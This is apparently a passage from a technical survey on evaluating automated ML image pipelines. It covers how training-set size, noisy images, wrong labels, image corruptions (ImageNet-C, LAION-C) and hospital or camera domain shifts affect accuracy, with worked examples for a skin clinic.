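Few researchers have tested how dataset size affects automated image tools. Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings*. They trained three commercial code-free services on five sets of pill photographs, with 41 to 896 images for each of 30 medicines. For comparison, they used their own code to train YOLO11, a pretrained open-source network. The task was object detection, so a correct answer had to identify the medicine and put a box in roughly the right place. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,440 test photographs taken under the same conditions as the training images.

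| Training images | Google Vertex AI | Microsoft Custom Vision | Amazon Rekognition | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,230 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| 3,450 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| 7,380 | 94.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 68.9 |
| 14,400 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| 26,880 | 91.6 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

Vertex AI did best with the smallest training set, and its score fell 11 points when the set nearly tripled. The test set is large enough that the standard error is at most one point, so sampling error does not explain the drop. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that the service picks different architectures for different amounts of data. But they ran it only once at each size, and ordinary variation between runs might also produce a drop this large.

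YOLO11 improved with each increase in training data, but its curve is hard to compare with the others because Ashraf and colleagues switched off its augmentation. The commercial services typically apply their own, and augmentation matters most when images are scarce. More data helped YOLO11 far more on unfamiliar images. Its accuracy on photographs from one hospital rose by 42 points, from 22.7% to 64.6%, compared with the 18-point rise in the table.

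Better-designed size tests exist for other tasks. *CODE-II* reports results for models that read electrocardiograms, trained on data from between 1,000 and 1,050,000 patients, with three runs at each size and a fixed test set. The gains slowed after about 15,000 patients. *HusMorph* is an app that learns to place landmarks on animal photographs. Its mean error on one landmark fell from 16 pixels with 50 training images to 5 pixels with 250, with almost no further improvement at 500.

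There is even less evidence on agent-built pipelines. Xue and colleagues tested IMPROVE on Kaggle contests with datasets of different sizes, but nobody appears to have published a test of an agent team on nested subsets of one image dataset.

Comparisons between frameworks have the same weakness when they group unrelated datasets by size. *Automated Machine Learning in Action* (Leyh, 2026) tested Auto-Keras, Auto-Sklearn, H2O and TPOT on 22 tabular datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. On two-class datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, H2O and TPOT had the highest AUC and the least variation. H2O also did best on small datasets with more than two classes, where TPOT and Auto-Keras lagged behind. That makes H2O a sensible first choice for a small table, but Leyh reports the margins only in box plots, without exact values, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

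Leyh's results also show why such groups cannot isolate the effect of size. On two-class tasks, the frameworks generally scored higher on the small datasets than on the large ones, but probably not because they had less data. Only five of the 15 two-class datasets have more than 10,000 rows, and one of those contains stock-market data on which even good models barely beat guessing. Only two of the seven datasets with more classes are large, and TPOT returned no result for one of them.

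### How pretraining changes the question

One variant of the power law that Yan and colleagues discuss adds a constant d to n, the number of labelled training images. Here, d can be thought of as the number of images that pretraining is worth. If pretraining were worth 10,000 cassava photographs, going from 100 to 1,000 labelled ones would raise the effective total only from 10,100 to 11,000. The learning curve would look almost flat, even though the network still depended on a great deal of data.

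*Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* reports an experiment that varied the amount of pretraining data, which ordinary size tests leave unchanged. Researchers trained a model called CT-CLIP on between 9.8% and 100% of a large collection of chest scans, then had it classify scans without any further training on labelled examples. Its scores rose steadily as the share grew. Users of such a model may need no labelled training images, but someone still has to collect the scans for pretraining.

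Pretraining probably helped Vertex AI reach 94% with 41 images of each pill, although Google does not disclose the network. Pretraining does not guarantee success with few images, since YOLO11 was also pretrained and reached only 63%. An evaluator should therefore record which pretrained network each run used, and could add a run without pretraining to see how much of the result comes from the user's own images.

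### Training on dirty images

In *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems*, Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2020) ran one of the first tests of automated pipelines on dirty data. They used TPOT, H2O and Auto-Keras, and two sets of greyscale images with ten classes each. Digits has 1,797 tiny pictures of handwritten numerals, and Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 larger pictures of clothing. The Digits images were too small for Auto-Keras.

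The researchers added either random noise or random rotation to the training images, the test images or both. The table gives accuracy in percent for noise with a standard deviation of 40% of the brightness range. Column headings list the training images first, then the test images.

| Dataset and system | Clean, clean | Clean, noisy | Noisy, noisy | Noisy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, H2O | 98.7 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 97.3 |
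| Digits, TPOT | 98.7 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, H2O | 90.5 | 44.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, TPOT | 88.2 | 49.2 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Auto-Keras | 92.5 | 28.3 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Auto-Keras with augmentation | 94.5 | 15.9 | 85.1 | 74.4 |

These are the best scores from several time limits, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, noise lowered the accuracy of the pipelines trained on clean clothing images by 39 to 79 points. Auto-Keras with augmentation had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest on noisy ones, where it did little better than guessing. Its augmentation used crops, flips and cutouts (blanked-out patches), none of which resembles noise.

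Training on noisy images recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise on Fashion-MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on clean test images by 7 to 20 points. The benefit also depended on the amount of noise in the training images. When trained on one noise level, Auto-Keras with augmentation did best at that level and worse on both cleaner and noisier images.

On Digits, training on noisy images helped H2O but lowered TPOT's accuracy on noisy test images by 5 points. Halvari and colleagues suggest that noise destroys information and that a small dataset leaves few good images to learn from. This is plausible, but the Digits images also have very low resolution. The test set has only about 450 images, so 5 points is about two standard errors if the two classifiers make independent mistakes.

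Rotation is less destructive because the shape remains intact. Pipelines trained on upright clothing scored 23% to 28% when the test images could be rotated by any angle, while those trained on rotated images scored 76% to 88%. Rotation works less well as a test on Digits, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

TPOT changed its pipelines the most when the images were dirty. For clothing images, it chose a random forest, which averages many decision trees, when the images were clean or rotated. It switched to a linear classifier when they were very noisy, in one case combining it with gradient boosting. H2O and Auto-Keras mostly kept their usual designs. However, Auto-Keras built networks with 68 to 483 layers in repeated six-hour runs on the same clean images, so a changed design does not prove that dirty images caused the change.

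### Wrong labels

To test the effect of wrong labels, an evaluator can change, say, 20% of the labels before giving the data to the pipeline, while keeping the test labels correct. The pipeline will then also validate its models on some wrong labels, as it would in real use.

If a share r of the labels in a two-class task is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy p has an expected measured accuracy of (1 − r)p + r(1 − p). With 20% flipped, models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score about 77% and 74%. The better model still leads on average, but by 3 points instead of 5. The standard error of its score on 1,000 validation images also rises from 0.7 points to 1.3.

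More data can compensate for random errors. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that a pretrained model for tables nearly matched the best possible classifier when 30% of the training labels were wrong, provided it had at least 5,000 examples.

Real labelling mistakes are more likely on ambiguous images, which makes the mistakes harder to remove. Many cleaning methods assume that a network learns correctly labelled examples faster than mislabelled ones, so they discard or relabel whatever it learns late. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tests this assumption with labels derived from degraded images. Networks learned the wrong labels as easily as the right ones because a wrong label could look plausible for a degraded image, so learning speed no longer distinguished the two. A skin clinic that labelled blurred photographs by eye might have this problem,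 but labels from biopsies do not depend on the photograph.

*Data augmentation with automated machine learning* (2024) describes data cleaning methods as ill-suited to images. This limitation helps explain why most experiments with automatic cleaning use tabular data. The paper surveys alternatives that change the training process, such as automatically searching for a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

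### Cleaning tables automatically

An automated search that can choose its own cleaning steps will not always benefit from them, because cleaning takes time away from training and every additional option increases the risk of overfitting the validation set. The search can also handle dirty data by choosing a model that ignores outliers or by relying on columns with fewer errors. Evaluators should therefore compare complete searches with and without cleaning tools under the same time limit. Testing one fixed model on dirty and clean data would not measure how the search adapts through its choice of model and columns.

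Cleaning is more valuable when none of the available models can recover the information that dirty data obscures. If a column contains both "Sr Engineer" and "Senior Engineer", the usual encoding treats them as unrelated categories. In *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data*, Bueno and Vanschoren (2026) tested GAMA, a framework that evolves pipelines much as TPOT does, on seven datasets with such columns. They then re-encoded the most predictive text column in each dataset so that similar spellings had similar numerical values.

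The original GAMA produced no model within an hour for two of the seven datasets. With the new encoding, it produced models for all seven, with accuracies of 78% and 66% on the two that had failed. Accuracy on a third dataset, with about 2,000 rows, rose from 50% to 68%. Accuracy on the other four changed by a percentage point or less. Two of those already had perfect scores, which suggests that some other column revealed the label. The new encoding added columns and slowed the search, so GAMA tried fewer pipelines on every dataset where it had previously succeeded.

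Automated label cleaning has had less success. In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) trained a program that uses a table's properties to set how much it relies on each of several error detectors. On average it did about as well as Confident Learning, an established method, performing better on some datasets and worse on others.

Language model agents can also look for errors directly. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) planted errors in the training data of three Kaggle datasets and gave agents a Python shell to find them. The agents could change the data but not the training program. They corrected implausible values within a row, such as high fish consumption in a landlocked country, but missed patterns across rows. In a table of hotel bookings, none noticed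 that the researchers had added 10 to every lead time in 2016.

No agent recovered all the lost performance. Two data scientists with an hour per dataset did not improve the results on the hotel table either, so that table was a hard test. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and even they did better with more tokens. With ten times as many, Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its improvement from 3.7% to 8.9% on a table of Titanic passengers and from 0.1% to 1.9% on the hotel bookings. Some of that gain may be luck, because the agents could submit many cleaned versions and the researchers kept the best score on the same held-out data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests the broader question of whether agents can devise a good strategy for selecting training data, but uses data for generative models rather than classifiers.

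## Testing on corrupted images

A corruption test measures the robustness of a trained classifier by damaging the test images in known ways and counting the extra mistakes. It works even on commercial services whose models are not public. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 experiment that made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels the wrong colour.

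### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most corruption tests use ImageNet-C or the smaller CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. To make ImageNet-C, they wrote programs that add 15 types of simulated damage, in four groups, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Group | Types | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
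| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local stretching, enlarging a small image, saving a small file |

Each type of damage has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged copies, and the set has 3.75 million images in all. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Neither set includes training images. Where possible, the programs also vary the damage within one severity. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud.

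Hendrycks and Dietterich made four extra types of corruption, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Developers can test on these while they are still making choices and save the main 15 for the final test. *BIRD* (2025) instead starts from networks that learned to handle the main 15, transfers their robustness to other networks, and tests those on the extra four. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count 15 types in ImageNet-C but 19 in CIFAR-10-C. Evaluators should check which types went into each average before comparing a result with a published one.

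### Two scores that can disagree

Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and let R(s, c) be the error rate of a fixed reference model on the same images. The corruption error for type c is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [R(1, c) + … + R(5, c)].

Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference. Its average error was 88.6% under Gaussian noise but only 56.5% under changes of brightness. Dividing a network's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error on the same type gives CE(c), which puts hard and easy types on a common scale. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. An mCE of 100% matches AlexNet, and lower is better.

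The relative version subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (R(s, c) − R(clean))].

The relative mCE is again the average over the corruption types. The following example uses invented error rates, in percent, for noise and brightness.

| | Clean | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 | Noise 4 | Noise 5 | Brightness, average of five |
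|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 60 | 72 | 82 | 90 | 96 | 50 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 76 | 88 | 20 |
| Model B | 30 | 38 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 82 | 35 |

The noise errors add up to 400 for the reference, 280 for model A and 300 for model B. Model A therefore has corruption errors of 280/400 = 70% for noise and 20/50 = 40% for brightness, which average to an mCE of 55%. Model B has corruption errors of 75% for noise and 70% for brightness, which average to an mCE of 72.5%.

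The relative version subtracts five times the clean error from each sum. Noise adds 200 to the reference, 230 to model A and 150 to model B, which gives 115% for A and 75% for B. Brightness adds 10 points on average to the reference, 10 to A and 5 to B, which gives 100% and 50%. The relative mCE is 107.5% for A and 62.5% for B, so B now looks much better.

The first score should matter more to most users, because a patient with a blurred photograph needs a correct answer, however well the classifier does on sharp ones. Error rates at each severity are more useful than either average. For example, Model B makes fewer mistakes than A at noise severities 4 and 5, which neither average shows, so it would be the better choice for a clinic with a very noisy camera.

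On real networks, mCE and relative mCE also disagree. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. JPEG compression, for instance, added about 17 percentage points to AlexNet's error and about 23 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

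### Does the best network on clean images stay the best?

Automated pipelines usually rank their candidates on clean validation images, so they could discard the one that performs best on corrupted images. For example, DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%).

To find out how common reversals are, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested every unique network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection that researchers use to compare architecture searches. The networks share an overall layout and differ only in a small repeated block. Each of the block's six connections can carry one of five operations: two sizes of convolution (a filter that scans the image for local patterns), average pooling, a plain copy, or nothing. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are unique.

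All the networks were trained with the same recipe for 200 passes over clean images. The only augmentation was random flipping and cropping, so none of the networks was trained on added noise or blur. Jung and colleagues tested each network on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C, and did the same with CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes.

The networks differed widely in their robustness to corruption. For most corruption types, the gap between the average network and the best one grew as the corruption became more severe. Jung and colleagues show this spread only in box plots. The range in their abstract, from 20% to 41% accuracy among networks with equal numbers of parameters, is for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make a particular network misclassify it.

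They also compared the rankings under different types of damage at severity 3, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They describe the rankings as "mostly uncorrelated", so a network that handles fog well may handle noise badly.

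Jung and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but they tested only one trained copy of each network per dataset. Two copies of one design can differ in robustness because they start from different random weights, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues ran four search algorithms that considered only accuracy on clean images. Each algorithm could evaluate up to 300 networks, and the searches were repeated 100 times. The chosen networks averaged between 55.5% and 56.9% accuracy across all the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, only about two or three percentage points below the best network in the whole collection, which reached 58.55%.

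This can be true even though the rankings are uncorrelated. Across the collection, average accuracy on corrupted images rises almost linearly with accuracy on clean images, partly because networks with more parameters do better on both. Averaging over 15 types of corruption probably cancels out a network's particular strengths and weaknesses and leaves its general quality, but this doesn't apply to a user whose camera produces only one kind of damage.

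Results were more encouraging in an earlier study, *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced NSGANetV1, a search that evolves networks for high accuracy and low computing cost. The study compared these networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with others of similar complexity, designed by people or by other searches. Networks that were more accurate on clean images tended to do better on corrupted ones too, and NSGANetV1's networks did noticeably better than the rest, although robustness played no part in the search.

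Lu and colleagues studied a few strong networks and 19 types of damage, so their result fits the straight line that Jung and colleagues found for average accuracy. It does not show that accuracy on clean images can be used to choose the right network for motion blur. They also stress that none of the networks counts as robust.

Some architecture searches target corruption robustness directly, but research in the field still relies heavily on scores on clean images. *ZAPS* (2026), for example, evaluates a new search method mainly by the clean accuracies recorded in NAS-Bench-201. A simple precaution is to test the ten best candidates from a clean-image search on the kinds of corruption that users will encounter.

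### Why a high score may only show familiarity

In 2019, networks trained on ImageNet had seen few images like those in ImageNet-C. Many current networks are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such networks on anything new. A high score might mean that a network handles unfamiliar corruptions well, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

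They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures that resemble each group of corruptions. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistical summaries of two image collections and grows as they differ. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new test set. These results show that the networks could have learned from damaged images, but not how much of their success comes from doing so.

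In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on about 336,000 images with the new distortions, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. Fine-tuning raised the network's average accuracy on the distortions from 57% to 88%. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%, so a test on clean images would not have shown which version had been fine-tuned on distorted ones.

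The new test set, also called LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to turn up on the web.

| Distortion | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and pulls the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent, coloured line segments |
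| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker |

The images come from ImageNet and belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 images per class. Each distortion has five intensities, which brings the full set to about 131,000 distorted images. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object.

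Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose chat models and 19 people. The participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a class, and gave 11,400 answers in total. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities, where guessing would score about 6%.

| | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | All six |
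|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, best model overall | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Best person on each distortion | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 47.0 |

EVA-G, a very large pretrained network, beat the best people by 12 points overall. Its lead comes entirely from three distortions (checkerboard, shapes and stickers), and the best people did better on the other three. Each participant saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one and small differences could be chance. Newer models have since appeared.

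The results are some evidence that modern networks can recognise objects despite unfamiliar kinds of damage. EVA-G had probably not been trained on these distortions, yet it scored more than three times as high as ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. But the networks do not solve the task as people do. When stickers hide nearly the whole object, a network can still use the background visible between them, and Li and colleagues think this is how some models outperform people. Correct answers based on the background would be of little use to a skin clinic, where the diagnosis depends on the lesion.

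LAION-C includes distortions that cameras don't produce, such as turning a photograph into a mosaic, so it is better at measuring how a model handles unfamiliar distortions in general than at predicting which real photographs the model will get wrong.

### What this means for a downloaded network

Most automated image pipelines download a pretrained network. Even if a pipeline's own "clean training" uses only sharp photographs, that network may already have been trained on millions of blurred ones. This concern also applies to IMPROVE's scores of about 95% on CIFAR-10-C, because its agents could choose pretrained networks.

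A network that learned about blur from web images has a real advantage at a clinic whose photographs are often blurred, and a blur test measures that advantage fairly. But a high score on blur and noise is not evidence that the network will also handle damage that is rare on the web, such as the streaks from a failing scanner.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to which network to download. Three medium-sized models that Li and colleagues tested had clean ImageNet accuracies of 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.6%, but their LAION-C scores were 36.4%, 47.1% and 42.2%, respectively. A pipeline that picks its network by clean accuracy would treat them as equal.

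The survey by Wang and colleagues found that larger models and training sets do not necessarily improve robustness to image corruption, and that large models gain little robustness for the computing they require.

ImageNet-C scores are still informative. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's correlation between the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings was 0.66, which means the two tests put about five out of six pairs of models in the same order. Where the rankings differ, LAION-C's is probably more useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar damage, and ImageNet-C's for ordinary damage.

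Researchers often test a pretrained network by freezing it and training only a linear classifier on its outputs, a method called linear probing. *DINOv3* (2025) uses this method to compare the DINOv3 network with other large networks and reports that DINOv3 is the most robust on ImageNet-C. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fits its probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tests them on CIFAR-10-C. Its fitting procedure is deterministic, so one run is enough.

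The same method gives an evaluator a baseline for a complete pipeline and takes little compute. Suppose a linear probe on the clinic's photographs loses 6 points under blur, while the pipeline's fully fine-tuned classifier loses 15. The downloaded network would then be robust enough for a classifier to lose only 6 points, and the pipeline's training would have made its classifier more fragile.

### Choosing corruptions that fit the use

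A skin clinic's photographs are more likely to suffer from poor focus, camera shake, dim light, a colour cast from the lamp or compression by a messaging app than from snow, so the evaluator doesn't need to test for snow. The evaluator can find out which faults occur by sorting a few hundred of the clinic's rejected photographs by what went wrong. Performance on artificially damaged images only weakly predicts performance at a new hospital, so this kind of test is most useful for finding problems at the clinic itself.

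Where no such photographs exist, a language model can suggest which alterations to test. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a tool that does this. The user describes the images and their purpose, and GPT-4o picks from 16 types of alteration, including noise, motion blur, shadow, rain and cloud cover. The researchers tried six domains: medical scans, driving, factory parts, faces, satellite pictures and food photographs. They asked GPT-4o ten times for each domain and kept the alterations it chose in most of the runs.

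GPT-4o's choices were sensible. It picked clouds for satellite pictures and never picked rain for medical scans. It also followed every rule on a short list of which alterations it should always or never choose for each domain.

These checks are easy to pass, however. Koddenbrock and colleagues ran GPT-4o at its least random setting, so agreement between the ten runs is not surprising. In their example prompt, they also ask for "augmentation recommendations", meaning useful ways to alter training images, rather than problems likely to occur in use. GPT-4o justified mirroring faces partly on the grounds that it adds variety to the dataset, but camera faults rarely mirror a face. The prompt should specify damage that is likely in use, and someone who works with the images should review the list.

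The study then used the chosen alterations to test CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, three networks that match images with text. CLIP, the reference network, had the lowest mCE in all six domains, but SigLIP had a slightly lower relative score on the medical images (0.99 compared with 1.00). That score is not a good reason to prefer SigLIP for medical use, because its accuracy on the clean medical images was 59%, compared with 97% for CLIP.

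The relative score can also become very large when the reference model loses little accuracy, because dividing by a small number exaggerates any difference. On faces, ALIGN's relative score was 14.78, although its mCE was only 1.20. The reference model had lost very little accuracy there, probably about one percentage point on average. Plain accuracies are safer in such cases.

DeepBench can also test a model without labels, by counting how often the model's answer changes when the image is damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich had used the same idea on short sequences of slightly altered images. Such a test helps a clinic that has thousands of photographs but few biopsy results. For CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, answers changed more often under the alterations that lowered accuracy more, and the correlations between the rate of changed answers and accuracy were between −0.79 and −1.00.

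Counting changed answers can still mislead when comparing models. On driving images, ALIGN changed its answers less often than CLIP, but Koddenbrock and colleagues found that it lost far more accuracy. A classifier that always outputs "benign" never changes its answer. The count works best as a first screen, followed by a labelled test of the corruption types that cause the most changes.

Evaluators should choose the severity of corruption as carefully as the type. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. In its tests of CLIP, Gaussian noise visibly lowered performance from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. A clinic can set its own severity scale by matching artificially blurred photographs by eye to ones with real blur. Evaluators should corrupt the photograph at its original resolution, before the pipeline shrinks it, because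 real blur occurs at that resolution and shrinking removes some of it.

Real photographs can also be dark and blurred at once, which ImageNet-C does not cover. Wang and colleagues' survey lists later test sets that fill some of the gaps. CCC applies corruptions in pairs, and ImageNet-3DCC uses scene geometry to make effects such as fog and blur more realistic.

Even a clinic whose images have one main problem should test several types of corruption, because a remedy for one can worsen results on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a noise-removal step before ResNet-50, and its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the step also removed fine detail from images with little noise. An agent that tested this step only on noisy images would have counted it as an improvement.

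Finally, the evaluator can weight each corruption type by how often it occurs. ImageNet-C weights all 15 types equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency. Suppose 80% of a clinic's photographs are sharp, 12% are slightly blurred and 8% are heavily compressed, and the classifier's accuracy on these groups is 94%, 85% and 70%. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 × 94 + 0.12 × 85 + 0.08 × 70 = 91%. That is three points below its accuracy on sharp photographs, but nearly half of its mistakes are on the 20% of photographs that are blurred or compressed.

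## Testing on new hospitals, cameras and places

Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes many things about the images at once, whereas a corruption test changes one known thing. To measure how well the classifier works after such a move, an evaluator needs real images from places whose data was not used to build it, and has to set aside all the images from those places before the pipeline runs.

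### Splitting by domain

Suppose the skin clinic belongs to a group of twelve clinics that plans to open a thirteenth. If the evaluator shuffles all the photographs into training, validation and test sets, every clinic contributes to all three. The test score then estimates how well the classifier will do on new photographs from the same twelve clinics. To estimate how well it will do at the thirteenth, the evaluator has to put all of a clinic's photographs in the same set, for instance with eight clinics for training, two for validation and two for testing.

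This design usually follows *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets. Two of them suit image pipelines especially well. In iWildCam, a classifier must sort photographs from motion-activated wildlife cameras into 182 classes, including "empty". In Camelyon17, it must detect tumour in small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals.

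| Set | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 images from 243 cameras | 302,436 patches from 3 hospitals |
| In-distribution validation | 7,314 images, same cameras, other days | 33,560 patches from the same slides |
| In-distribution test | 8,154 images, same cameras, other days | None |
| Out-of-distribution validation | 14,961 images from 32 other cameras | 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital |
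| Out-of-distribution test | 42,791 images from 48 other cameras | 85,054 patches from a fifth hospital |

Evaluators can use the in-distribution sets as a baseline, because 70% accuracy at a new hospital is hard to interpret without the accuracy at the old ones. With two separate groups of unseen domains, developers can use one for decisions such as when to stop training and keep the other for the final score.

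The frames that a wildlife camera takes in one burst belong in the same set, as do several photographs of one patient, and Koh and colleagues kept each burst together. They gave Camelyon17 no in-distribution test set because, in practice, nobody would have labels for a random sample of patches from a slide but not the rest. An evaluator who wants one could hold back whole slides from the training hospitals.

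A group with only five clinics has too few to set aside two for validation and two for testing, so it can instead run the pipeline five times, leaving out a different clinic each time. Each run has to repeat the whole search, as in a size test.

### What a random split hides

The contest that produced the Camelyon17 slides included all five hospitals in both its training and test sets. Koh and colleagues measured how much a little training data from the test hospital affects accuracy. Networks trained on the three training hospitals averaged 71.0% accuracy over ten runs on nine of the ten slides from the fifth hospital. Adding the tenth slide to the training data raised accuracy on the same nine slides to 82.9%. The results varied considerably between runs, but the 12-point rise is more than three standard errors.

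That was one extra slide on top of thirty. A random split of the patches would put most of every slide from every hospital into the training set, so the test score would probably be much closer to the 93% that the networks reached at the training hospitals.

In Camelyon17, hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, and even one slide contains information about the local stain. Wildlife cameras have a similar problem because each one always films the same background and tends to record the same animals. A classifier can learn that a particular clearing usually contains turkeys. This improves the test score under a random split, where the same clearing also appears in the test set, but is useless at a new site.

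An evaluator can measure the effect by running the pipeline once on a random split and once on a split by domain, with equal numbers of training images. If the first score is 92% and the second is 81%, the random split overstated performance on new domains by 11 points.

### Shift gap and worst-domain score

The shift gap is the drop in accuracy, or another score, from familiar to unseen domains. The table gives percentages from ordinary training, without automated search. The Camelyon17 reference comes from the in-distribution validation set.

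| Dataset and score | Training domains | Unseen domains, validation | Unseen domains, test | Shift gap on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7 | 62.7 | 71.6 | 4.1 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 | 22.9 |

The iWildCam classifiers score 16 points lower on new cameras than on familiar ones by macro F1, but 4 points lower by accuracy. Accuracy mostly reflects common classes, and about a third of the photographs are empty. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, including rare species, which is why Koh and colleagues prefer it for monitoring endangered animals.

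Results also differ between the two groups of unseen cameras, although cameras were assigned to the groups at random. Accuracy is 9 points higher on the test cameras than on the validation cameras, while macro F1 is 6 points lower. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of classes, since the validation cameras took fewer empty photographs. A shift gap therefore depends on both the classifier and the particular new places tested, and could be quite different for another set of places.

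Camelyon17 also shows that a large test set doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of accuracy at a new hospital. With 85,054 test patches, the usual formula gives a standard error of less than 0.2 points, yet accuracy at the two unseen hospitals differs by almost 15 points. Some difference was expected, because Koh and colleagues chose the most unusual-looking hospital for the test and stopped training when accuracy peaked at the other one. Still, for estimating accuracy at another hospital, the sample size is only two. Accuracy at the test hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the benchmark calls for ten runs on this dataset instead of the usual three.

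A shift gap can also arise because the new domain is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting ears of wheat, which is more difficult in densely planted fields, even for a model trained on them. The best check is to add some images from the new domain to the training set and test on the rest, as they did with the extra slide. Training on that slide recovered 12 points, so the difficulty of the new hospital's images can't explain that part of the gap. One slide is very little data, and a larger sample might have recovered more.

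Models sometimes do worse on certain groups or places for reasons other than distribution shift. For example, models that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police had a weapon did worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups or locations didn't help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data there were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

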